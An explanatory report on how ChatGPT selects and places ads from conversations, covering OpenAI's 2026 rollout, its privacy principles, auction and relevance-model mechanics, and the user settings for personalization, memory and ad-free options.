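# How ChatGPT chooses ads from conversations, and what OpenAI promises about privacy

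## Why ChatGPT has ads and who sees them

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, the company that makes it, says in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use it each week. ChatGPT was released without ads in 2022, and OpenAI earned its money from subscriptions and from businesses that paid for its models. On 9 February 2026, the company began showing ads to some users in the United States, a step it explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

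The basic ad appears below ChatGPT's answer in a separate box labeled "sponsored." In OpenAI's example, someone asks for help with a potluck dinner, ChatGPT gives planning tips, and a grocer's ad below them offers an enchilada kit, with its price and cooking time.

### The plans with ads and the plans without

ChatGPT shows ads only on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no ads. Go began as a trial in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

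Go subscribers pay OpenAI and still see ads. Free users can turn ads off without paying if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI described this option only for the Free plan and pointed everyone else who dislikes ads to Plus or Pro.

The February test covered only logged-in adults. By early May, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, an article in the advertising trade publication Digiday. Logged-out users have no account in which to state their age or change an ad setting.

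### OpenAI's reason, and the money behind it

OpenAI says ads pay for free access. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, wrote on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that access to capable AI will decide whether the technology "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides", and that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Five days later, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported.

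Outside observers put more weight on the company's finances. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) tied the decision to a wish for more varied revenue before a possible stock market listing. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), a critical essay from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited leaked internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. SmarterX, which publishes commentary on AI in business, said that the great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

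These explanations are compatible. Every chatbot message costs money to process, so a free service with a billion users needs outside funding, and a company losing billions has reason to look for it. Ad revenue can help fund free access, but the phrase "ads support free access" does not commit OpenAI to spending it that way. OpenAI has not published what the Free plan costs or how much of the ad revenue goes towards it. The company's tone also changed. In February it described a test meant for learning. By June, at the advertising industry's annual festival in Cannes, it was describing itself as "clearly in the advertising business now", as the trade publication AdExchanger reported in *At its first ever Cannes*.

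### What Sam Altman had said in 2024

The decision drew attention partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken bluntly against advertising. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hated ads "just as an aesthetic choice" and called online advertising "a momentary industry". Benzinga's *Marketing professor says promos in chatbots inevitable* quoted the remarks at the time.

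The better-known comments came a few weeks later, on 1 May 2024, in an interview at Harvard's Memorial Church. Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, a catalogue entry for the recording, names the interviewer as Patrick Chung of the venture capital firm Xfund. Chung was also Altman's first investor, according to HKS Student Review's *An interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. When asked whether OpenAI might ever run on advertising, Altman acknowledged that ads had given the early internet a business model, but said they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service". SmarterX quotes his two often-repeated lines: "Ads plus AI is sort of uniquely unsettling to me" and "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

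Altman also described an alternative that day, in which rich people would keep paying so that people who could not afford to pay could use ChatGPT for free, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). (Tubefilter, an online video news site, wrongly dates the talk to October 2024.) The 2026 arrangement keeps part of that design. Subscribers on the more expensive plans still pay and still see no ads, while advertisers now help pay for everyone else.

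Altman's view had softened before the launch. In later remarks, which Search Engine Land presented alongside his earlier ones, he said he loved Instagram's ads and had bought things through them that he would never otherwise have found. He thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net gain for the user, though he did not yet know what it was.

The launch hardly broke a promise, because Altman's phrase "last resort" allowed for ads and he introduced his dislike of them as a personal bias. His remark about incentives is harder to dismiss because it was an argument, not a matter of taste, and a company's need for revenue doesn't answer it. The closest thing to an answer depends heavily on OpenAI's stated principles. Simo wrote in a January post that by building the ad business on them from the start, OpenAI "can align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT".

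### The five principles of January 2026

OpenAI published five, before it had shown a single ad:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, and of making AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels them clearly and keeps them separate from those answers.
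- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells users' data to them.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, clear the data that OpenAI uses for ads, and always find some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue.

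Users can check whether an ad is labeled or a setting exists, but nobody outside OpenAI can observe whether it ranks trust above revenue. OpenAI has promised to offer an ad-free paid plan without committing to a price.

Since then, OpenAI has given some of the five principles more prominence than others. Its update of 26 March and its May announcement of new tools for advertisers both reduce the principles to independent answers, private conversations and user control. The February launch post keeps all five headings, but the text under "Long-term value" is about helping people to discover products and omits the sentence about time spent. OpenAI has not withdrawn that commitment, but it has repeated it less than the others.

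### From a US test to 89 countries

The advertising business grew quickly, and most of the disputes about it concern features that did not exist in February. The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 9 February: OpenAI began the US test.
- 16–17 April: ads went live in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads international expansion*.
- 5 May: OpenAI opened a trial version of Ads Manager, a website where US businesses can buy ads without going through a salesperson, and let advertisers pay per click as well as per view. It announced both in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).
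- 11 August: OpenAI announced that ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.
- Late August: ads reached 31 more European countries, among them Germany, France, Italy and Spain, under a plan that OpenAI had set out on 18 August in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).
- 31 August: OpenAI reported $1 billion in annualized ad revenue and availability in over 40 countries, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).
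- 5 October: OpenAI introduced a picture-based ad that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).
- 21 October: OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89.

Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported that the October format moved ads to the processing time between prompts, while the user waits. Keys (2026), in *ChatGPT to begin displaying image-based ad spots*, reported that the format was due to start in the United States later that month with a handful of committed buyers.

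The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 83, up from 63 in September. But adding 26 countries to 63 makes 89, so OpenAI's own number is more likely to be correct.

Falling prices and easier buying brought in smaller advertisers. At launch OpenAI was reportedly asking $60 per thousand views, about three times Meta's average, according to Tubefilter. By April the reported price had dropped to between $15 and $40, depending on the category, and The Keyword put the minimum spend at $50,000, down from $200,000 or more. Ads Manager then let in companies that could not have spent that much. OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers in late March, and by 21 October over 100,000 had run a campaign at some point, though the number active at any one time may be much lower.

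Revenue figures for ChatGPT's ads are almost always run rates, which scale revenue from a recent period, perhaps a month or a day, up to a full year. The US test passed a $100 million run rate within six weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. The run rate was $1 billion in August. In early December, Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

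The $2 billion figure is the safer guide. Friar cautioned that the higher one extrapolates from a single peak day, according to *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. OpenAI sold roughly $8 million of ads that day, which was one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

Ads remain a small part of OpenAI's income. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. At that rate, ads would bring in about 4 to 6 per cent of the total, depending on which of Friar's numbers one uses. The article also cites a forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash this year. Ads currently cover little of that gap, but ad revenue was rising fast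 while total revenue had barely moved in two months, so the company has a strong reason to keep expanding advertising.

### Two ways to target an ad, and what memory is

Advertisers pay more for an ad that reaches somebody likely to want the product, and there are two broad ways of finding that person.

Contextual targeting means choosing an ad based on what the person is reading or discussing now. A car maker does this when it buys space in a motoring magazine. OpenAI does it too in its own example, where a person researching recipes in ChatGPT sees an ad for meal kits or grocery delivery. Behavioural targeting means choosing an ad based on a record of what the person did earlier. If somebody spent a week asking ChatGPT about marathon training and then started a new chat about a spreadsheet, an ad for running shoes in the new chat would be behavioural, because it would be based on the earlier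 chats.

Privacy advocates have usually considered contextual targeting the milder of the two, because it doesn't require a file on the individual. The difference is smaller in a chatbot, where an ad based only on the current conversation can still draw on a lot of information about the person. Every reader of a car magazine sees the same page, but ChatGPT users write much of the text that their ads are matched to. OpenAI uses it as a selling point that people tell ChatGPT their goals, priorities and constraints.

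ChatGPT's ads use both methods. OpenAI always uses the current conversation to choose ads. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also use what it calls the "broader ChatGPT experience", which includes earlier chats, memory, and the ads a person has clicked or hidden.

Memory is a ChatGPT feature that predates the ads. It saves facts about a user, such as a nut allergy or an employer's name, and lets ChatGPT refer to the user's earlier chats. Someone who has mentioned the allergy once doesn't have to mention it again when asking for a recipe. The "Personalize ads" setting lets information from outside the current chat influence ads as well. Users who turn it off can still see ads that match their current conversation.

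## How an ad is matched to a conversation

For months after the launch, OpenAI said little more than that it matched available ads to the topic of the chat. More detail came out in October 2026. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages, and *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) described the stages around that model. OpenAI has still not released the model, its training data or the weight of each factor in the final choice, so outsiders have to guess how several of the decisions are made.

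### From a prompt to a shortlist of ads

In OpenAI's potluck example, the user might read the planning tips and reply, "Something cheaper, and I don't have an oven" (an invented follow-up). That message doesn't mention food, a party or a product, so the software would have to use the earlier messages to identify the subject before choosing an ad. This is rarely necessary with an ordinary search query.

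OpenAI documents fairly well which chats and which ads are eligible. According to its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the potluck chat can carry an ad if the user is on the Free or Go plan and the account doesn't appear to belong to a minor. The subject must also be one that OpenAI allows ads near, which excludes health, for example. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers lists what can stop an ad from running: a pending review, an unverified account, a payment problem, an exhausted budget or a campaign that has ended. Advertisers also choose the countries, and often the cities or postal codes, where their ads can run, and they can target devices specifically enough to separate the iPhone app from ChatGPT in an iPhone's browser, as OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* explains. They can also upload lists of people to include or exclude.

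Next, the ad system works out what the chat is about. EconoTimes reports that it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts about similar things have similar numbers, so an index can quickly find the ads whose numbers are closest to those of the conversation. The index gives up a little accuracy for speed because the ad has to be ready in time to appear with the answer. In a separate step, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and also nominates ads.

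For the potluck chat, the queries might be "no-bake party food for ten" or "budget taco kit", but these are guesses because OpenAI doesn't disclose the real ones. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, advertisers can't see the queries that matched their ads, and OpenAI has no plans to give them reports showing which prompts led to an ad.

OpenAI compares the conversation with the ad's title, its text, the page it links to and the advertiser's context hints, according to *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. Context hints describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which the product may be relevant. The advertiser writes them for an ad group, a set of ads on one theme, and they cover what the short ad leaves out. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT* recommends phrases that describe a need or a situation over single words. A grocer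 might write "people planning a shared meal who are short of time or money", which fits the potluck chat even though the two share hardly any words.

In ordinary search advertising, a company can bid on an exact phrase and know that its ad will compete whenever someone types it. OpenAI says that context hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. Instead, the advertiser describes its ideal customer, and OpenAI uses software to determine who fits the description. Some larger advertisers can also name phrases they want to avoid, but only if they qualify for that option. Nobody outside the company knows how much weight the hints carry relative to the ad's text or the linked page.

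According to EconoTimes, the system then checks the nominated ads for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, checks them against the advertiser's targeting choices, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget, and removes duplicates. An auction picks the winner and sets the price. After the auction, the system can still drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late, in which case the potluck answer appears without an ad.

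### From relevance alone to relevance and bids

In its February launch post, OpenAI said that when choosing between several advertisers, it would show the one "most relevant to your chat" first. The technology news site TechInformed reported that OpenAI's help page had the same rule at the time. By October, OpenAI had changed the rule on that page. It now says that it considers "a combination of factors, including relevance and advertiser bids" when deciding which ad comes first, and that it selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes".

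OpenAI doesn't define "outcomes" for users, but its documentation for advertisers partly explains the term. In campaigns aimed at purchases or sign-ups, the system considers ad quality, relevance, and the likelihood of a click and of a conversion, according to OpenAI's *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*.

OpenAI has never disclosed the formula that combines these factors. The advertising industry has a common one for ads that charge by the click, in which the platform multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of a click. The product is the money that the platform can expect from showing the ad once. Suppose that two ads compete for the potluck chat:

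| Ad | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Expected revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kit | $3 | 1% | $30 |
| Grocery delivery | $5 | 0.5% | $25 |

The meal kit wins despite its lower bid because people are twice as likely to click on it. But if the grocery service raises its bid to $7, the expected revenue from its ad rises to $35 and it wins instead, although users are no more interested in it than before. Under the February rule, the meal kit would have come first whatever the grocery service bid, assuming that the chance of a click is a fair measure of relevance, which it isn't always.

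OpenAI has described its method to advertisers as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. With the bids in the table, the meal kit company would pay $2.50 a click instead of its $3 bid, because ten clicks at $2.50 come to $25, the same as the grocery service's expected revenue. "Relevance-weighted" suggests that a close match to the chat matters beyond making a click more likely. OpenAI might multiply each ad's score by a relevance rating, or discard every ad below some minimum relevance. These designs would treat an ad with a high bid but a mediocre match quite differently, and OpenAI has not revealed whether it uses either.

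A later version of the same page omits the sentence about the auction. OpenAI seems to have kept the auction, though, since its documentation for conversion campaigns still describes it as setting the price of a click.

At launch OpenAI sold only views, and if every advertiser paid about the same price, bids would have had little effect on which ad was shown. When it added payment by the click in May, it suggested a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Advertisers can now also let OpenAI bid for them. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes a setting, the default for eligible new ad groups, in which its software sets and adjusts bids to get as many clicks or conversions as the budget allows. OpenAI then both runs the auction and chooses these advertisers' bids, so a winning bid may reflect its estimate of what a click is worth rather than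 a figure the advertiser picked. Advertisers on other platforms accept similar arrangements.

Advertisers also bid through tools other than OpenAI's own. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads for ChatGPT.

The change doesn't seem to have broken a promise. OpenAI's five January principles don't mention how it ranks ads, and its February post described the ranking rule as what the company did "during the test". OpenAI disclosed the new practice on its help page. But the February post is still online with its original wording, beneath updates that run to August, and a user who reads only that post would conclude that money plays no part in the order of ads.

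### How a model learns which ads are relevant

Microsoft has published many details about how its ad system works that OpenAI has not published about its own. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft built and deployed in its chatbot, Copilot. The paper doesn't show how OpenAI trains its models, but the two systems are similar in outline. In both, a language model turns the conversation into search queries, and other software finds and ranks the ads.

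Copilot's system first decides whether any ad belongs in the chat. If so, a language model writes one to three queries and picks three of the ads that come back. After the user has seen them, another model, which the paper calls the evaluator, judges whether each ad was relevant to the whole conversation. These judgments are used to train the rest of the system, so the other parts learn the evaluator's standard of relevance.

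Microsoft trained that relevance model in five steps:

1. The team wrote a guideline on what counts as relevant, and people used it to label 32,000 examples, each a conversation paired with an ad.
2. For each pair, a language model wrote out the reasoning that would lead from the guideline to the human label.
3. An automatic check removed reasoning that contradicted the label or the guideline, which left 30,000 pairs.
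4. The team took an existing model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and trained it on 27,000 of the pairs to reproduce the reasoning and the label.
5. It used the last 3,000 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each case several times and the training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average.

Such a model can mistakenly accept an irrelevant ad or reject a relevant one, and reducing the first mistake usually increases the second. Zuo and colleagues considered accepting an irrelevant ad worse, because the user sees it, but nobody notices that a relevant ad is missing.

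The last step made the model better at rejecting irrelevant ads. The researchers compared their model with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was given the guideline as an instruction but had no special training. After step 4, the Microsoft model accepted 10 per cent more relevant ads than GPT-5, but also 6 per cent more irrelevant ones. After step 5, it accepted nearly 13 per cent fewer irrelevant ads than GPT-5 and less than 1 per cent fewer relevant ones. These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't work out how many irrelevant ads still got through.

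Microsoft scored the model on the earlier decision of whether to show an ad at all. The model gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for missing a suitable moment and lost two for showing an ad where none belonged.

The usual form of the training method, called GRPO, can cancel out the heavier penalty for unwanted ads. It takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a case and gets one wrong. If it showed an unwanted ad, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −2, with an average of 0.25, so the wrong attempt is 2.25 below average. If it missed an opportunity, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the wrong attempt is 1.5 below average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both figures into −1.73, so the model would learn that the two mistakes are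 equally bad. Microsoft left out the division. The resulting model recognized as many suitable moments as GPT-5 did, with 39 per cent fewer unwanted ads.

The model had to learn to recognize when a user only wants advice. In one of the paper's test cases, a user asks which shade of concealer would suit them, and Copilot explains how to judge skin tone. GPT-5 approved an ad because the user would probably need to buy concealer. The human label was no, because the user wanted advice that the chatbot could give by itself. The potluck chat is a similar borderline case. Planning tips alone answer the question, and whether an ad for an enchilada kit helps or intrudes depends on where the company draws the line.

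Although the new system judges each ad carefully, it showed ads 74 per cent more often in a 20-day experiment with real Copilot users, and it raised Microsoft's revenue per thousand by 22 per cent.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it balances the same two mistakes. In March, it reported low dismissal rates and ads that were becoming more relevant, but gave no figures. *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026), an August article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, was less favorable. It reported that ChatGPT delivered clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after the click. If that pattern is general, the likelihood of a click is a poor measure of relevance, and a system that learned only from clicks would count those ads as successes.

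### Where the ad appears

The winning ad for the potluck chat appears below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. According to EconoTimes, a separate model adds a neutral introduction to each ad. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI could also change headlines, resize pictures, translate the text and adjust the link to make an ad more relevant.

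In February, ads appeared only below answers and only for logged-in users. TechInformed listed Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, among the places without ads at the time, but the current help page doesn't mention it. OpenAI later added logged-out users, who it says see only ads suitable for all audiences. It is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. These show several pictures from one advertiser and disappear when the user's image is ready. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, have no ads.

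OpenAI has also tested showing more than one advertiser in the same ad placement. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* described the test as limited to a small subset of ads.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer a labeled ad to come after the answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 258 chatbot conversations with a suitable ad and placed the ad in four positions: before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it. Apart from the ad's position, the versions differed only in small changes of wording to make the ad fit. People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, including which version they preferred and which ad they would be more likely to click. They did this once with a "sponsored" label on the ad and once without, making 18,576 judgments in all.

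The researchers turned the judgments into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a position with no advantage would score 0.25. When the ad was labeled, people preferred it at the end of the answer, which scored 0.36, compared with 0.25 for late in the answer and 0.18 for the front. Without the label, they preferred it late in the answer (0.35) rather than at the end (0.28). An ad inside the text apparently reads smoothly when it isn't labeled as an ad.

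Many critics fear that ads will move into the chatbot's answer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw this risk too, and doubted that advertisers would stay content with a clearly labeled box. In the study by Ai and colleagues, however, the end position also had the highest score for likely clicks, with or without the label. That weakens the commercial case for moving ads into the answer, at least where advertisers pay for clicks. The evidence is indirect, because participants only said which ad they would click if they had to choose, and they saw short text ads rather than ChatGPT's own ads, which are cards with pictures.

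### Do ads affect the answers?

OpenAI says that ads "run on separate systems from our chat model" and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. According to the October account, as reported by EconoTimes, the ad services have their own models and code, and ChatGPT's answer still arrives if they fail or run late.

The ad system needs the conversation to choose an ad, and when ads personalization is on, it can also use the replies that ChatGPT has tailored to the user. By default, the chat model receives nothing about the ad. So in the potluck chat, ChatGPT's suggestion of enchiladas may help bring up an ad for an enchilada kit, but the grocer's payment should not influence that suggestion.

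The researcher Buchodi, in *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to the phones of consenting participants and found that ads came in the same stream as the answer. AI Beat (2026), which summarized the findings in April, added that the ad data arrived between pieces of the answer's text while the model was still producing it. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because two separate systems can send their output over one connection. But the recordings can't confirm the claim, since they show how an ad is delivered and not what went into the answer.

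Users can share an ad with the chat model by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. They can then ask about the ad, for example whether an enchilada kit is enough for ten people. OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence on the reply. The exchange becomes part of the chat, and ChatGPT can refer to it in later conversations if the user's settings allow it. Hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.

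In September OpenAI began testing a newer format, Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, the user can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The advertiser pays for a chatbot to take part in this conversation, but the user leaves ChatGPT's answer to reach it. OpenAI says that when someone messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages sent to it directly.

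Altman has emphasized keeping ads separate from answers above all. In November 2025 he said letting companies pay to rank higher in ChatGPT's recommendations would be "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*.

No outsider appears to have published a test of whether ads change ChatGPT's answers, though a basic one would be feasible. Free users can switch ads off in exchange for lower usage limits, so a researcher could send the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers recommend companies that advertise. The accounts would need memory turned off and the same underlying model, and the researcher would need to repeat each question many times because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time.

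A difference between the two groups would be strong evidence against OpenAI's claim, but finding none would rule out only the crudest kind of influence, where answers change just for accounts that see ads. If OpenAI trained the chat model to mention products more often to create more openings for ads, every account would get the same altered answers. Detecting that would require comparing answers over time, and OpenAI updates its models so often that an outsider would struggle to separate the effect of advertising from other changes.

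## Past chats and memory as ad signals, on by default

OpenAI chose the potluck ad from a single conversation. When ads personalization is on, it can also use past chats and memory. Outside Europe, personalization is generally on by default, but users can turn it off.

### What personalization adds

When OpenAI announced its plans in January, it said it would test ads when there was a relevant product "based on your current conversation", though it also promised that users could turn off personalization. It gave more detail at the launch on 9 February, saying it would match ads with the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads.

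On its current help page, OpenAI lists what it can use when personalization is on:

- past chats and memory
- ad history, meaning the ads a user has viewed, clicked or hidden, and a list of topics that OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant
- ChatGPT's replies in the current chat, including the ones it has personalized

Users can see their ad history and topics in the settings. At launch, OpenAI called the topics "interests" and based them on a user's reactions to ads, according to the settings panel text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026). OpenAI's current description leaves open whether chats also contribute.

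OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for memory, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI doesn't explain on its ads page whether a fact ChatGPT picked up from an email can influence an ad. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it omits some details, so it isn't a full list of what might affect their ads.

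It is also unclear how far back the ad system looks. OpenAI says ChatGPT may "reference recent chats when selecting an ad" but doesn't define "recent". Saved memories can be much older than recent chats, because ChatGPT stores them separately from the chats they came from.

Memory can also affect ads through personalized replies. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and suggests a lentil dish, lentils become part of the current chat, which the ad system uses. OpenAI mentions personalized replies only for people who have personalization on, which implies that the ad system ignores these replies for everyone else. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would separate them from the rest of the chat.

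### Where the setting starts on

OpenAI's launch post and help page explain how to turn personalization off, but neither states whether it is on by default. The evidence for the US test comes mostly from third parties. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a blog post from the day after the launch, said that personalization was on by default and that users had to find the setting to turn it off. TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out* likewise said that past chats would affect the ads of anyone who had memory on and had not opted out. Search Engine Land, which looked at the settings before the launch, called the use of past conversations "an option", which could describe a setting that was on or off by default.

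These sources are modest, but OpenAI's own wording also suggests that ads draw on past chats by default. The launch post presents past chats as an ordinary part of matching ads to users. In its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI says it personalizes ads for Free and Go users "subject to your settings" and doesn't mention asking them first.

Later reports are more definite about the default setting. Teixeira (2026) reported in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, for the Brazilian news agency Folhapress, that OpenAI had switched on the use of chat history by default when ads reached Brazil in August. In December, Zoltan (2026) wrote in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* that personalization was the default wherever OpenAI offered it.

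That rule probably doesn't hold in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, requires the user's consent for personalized ads. OpenAI doesn't yet offer them in the EEA or Switzerland. Separate reports cover the United States and Brazil, but the evidence for countries such as Canada and Japan is Zoltan's general statement.

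For a while, it was unclear whether users outside the United States had the controls. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI's help page still limited them to US users, although ads had been running in Canada, Australia and New Zealand since April. The page may have been out of date, because Teixeira's report from the same day promised Brazilian readers instructions for the off switch. The help page now says that Free and Go users have the controls wherever ads are available or soon will be.

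### What each choice leaves in use

The switches are in ChatGPT's settings, under "Ads controls". Wherever ads appear, OpenAI can also use the person's general location and language.

| Choice | What OpenAI can still use to choose ads | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | Current chat, past chats, memory, ad history, topics | No money or messages |
| "Past chats and memory" off | Current chat, ad history, topics | Some relevance |
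| "Personalize ads" off | Current chat | More relevance; the ads remain |
| Temporary Chat | No ads | The chat stays out of the user's history and adds nothing to memory |
| Ads-Free (Free plan only) | No ads | Fewer messages; possible loss of tools such as image generation and deep research |
| Plus or Pro | No ads | Money: Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, and Pro costs more |

As Notebookcheck points out, people often confuse turning off personalization with turning off ads. Only the second costs them messages, features or money.

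OpenAI warns that people who choose Ads-Free may reach their limits more often, but it doesn't say how many messages they lose. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*, whose writer tried the option in August, called the company evasive. The writer had expected an ad under an answer to be mildly irritating and running out of messages mid-conversation to be much worse. Without a number, other users can only find out how many messages they would lose by trying Ads-Free themselves.

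OpenAI's instructions for switching to Ads-Free have five steps, from opening the settings to confirming the change. Switching back can take one step, because when users reach their message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner that offers a paid plan or a "Show ads" button.

OpenAI has strengthened its January promise of a way to avoid ads by adding "a free no-ads option with additional limits" on its help page. But it also says there that the ways to avoid ads may vary by region and over time, so free users can't be sure they will keep this option.

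Go subscribers can turn off personalization, but they can't choose Ads-Free. To avoid ads, they must either return to the Free plan, with its lower limits, or upgrade to Plus for another $12 a month in the United States. In January, OpenAI listed expanded memory among Go's benefits, so it can use a feature these subscribers pay for to help choose their ads.

ChatGPT can use existing memories in a Temporary Chat if the user picks "Personalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and follows the account's settings, so OpenAI could then presumably use it for ads like any other past chat.

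Windows Report's *You Can Avoid ChatGPT Ads on the Free Plan* suggested another way to avoid ads, which was to use ChatGPT without signing in. That stopped working reliably once OpenAI began showing ads to logged-out users.

### An illustration: a new baby and a used car

Suppose a user told ChatGPT about a new baby last month. Today, in a new chat, the user asks which used car under $20,000 costs the least to run. The invented ads below illustrate what OpenAI's stated rules permit.

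With all of these settings on, the user might see an ad for a family car or a child seat, because OpenAI can combine today's question with news the user shared last month. An ordinary used-car dealer could still win the ad auction.

If the user turns off "Past chats and memory", OpenAI can no longer use last month's conversation about the baby to choose ads. But if the user clicked an ad for strollers that month, the click is in their ad history and may have added baby products to their topics. OpenAI can still use both the history and the topics.

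Information about the baby could also influence the ads through ChatGPT's answer. Turning this switch off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using memory in its replies, so it might recommend a car with room for a child seat. OpenAI says past chats and memory won't inform the ads when the switch is off. But it also says it can use personalized replies for ads while "Personalize ads" is on, and it hasn't explained which rule applies when a reply draws on memory.

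With "Personalize ads" off, OpenAI should be choosing ads based only on the question about cheap used cars, plus the user's location and language. Ads for dealers, insurance or car loans would all fit. If the user then writes that the trunk has to hold a stroller, ads for family cars become possible again, because that detail is part of the current chat.

In a Temporary Chat, on Ads-Free, or on Plus or Pro, the user would see no ad at all.

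### What "Delete ads data" removes

The settings also include a "Delete ads data" option, which clears the ad history and topics. OpenAI then stops using them for ads, but it can keep them for up to 30 days before removing them from its servers. In the car example, this would delete the click on the stroller ad but not the chat about the baby or any memory of it. OpenAI could keep using that chat and memory for ads if personalization were still on.

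Removing information about the baby from ChatGPT altogether takes more work. OpenAI explains on its memory page that the user has to delete both the chat and any memory ChatGPT saved from it, because deleting one doesn't automatically delete the other. OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

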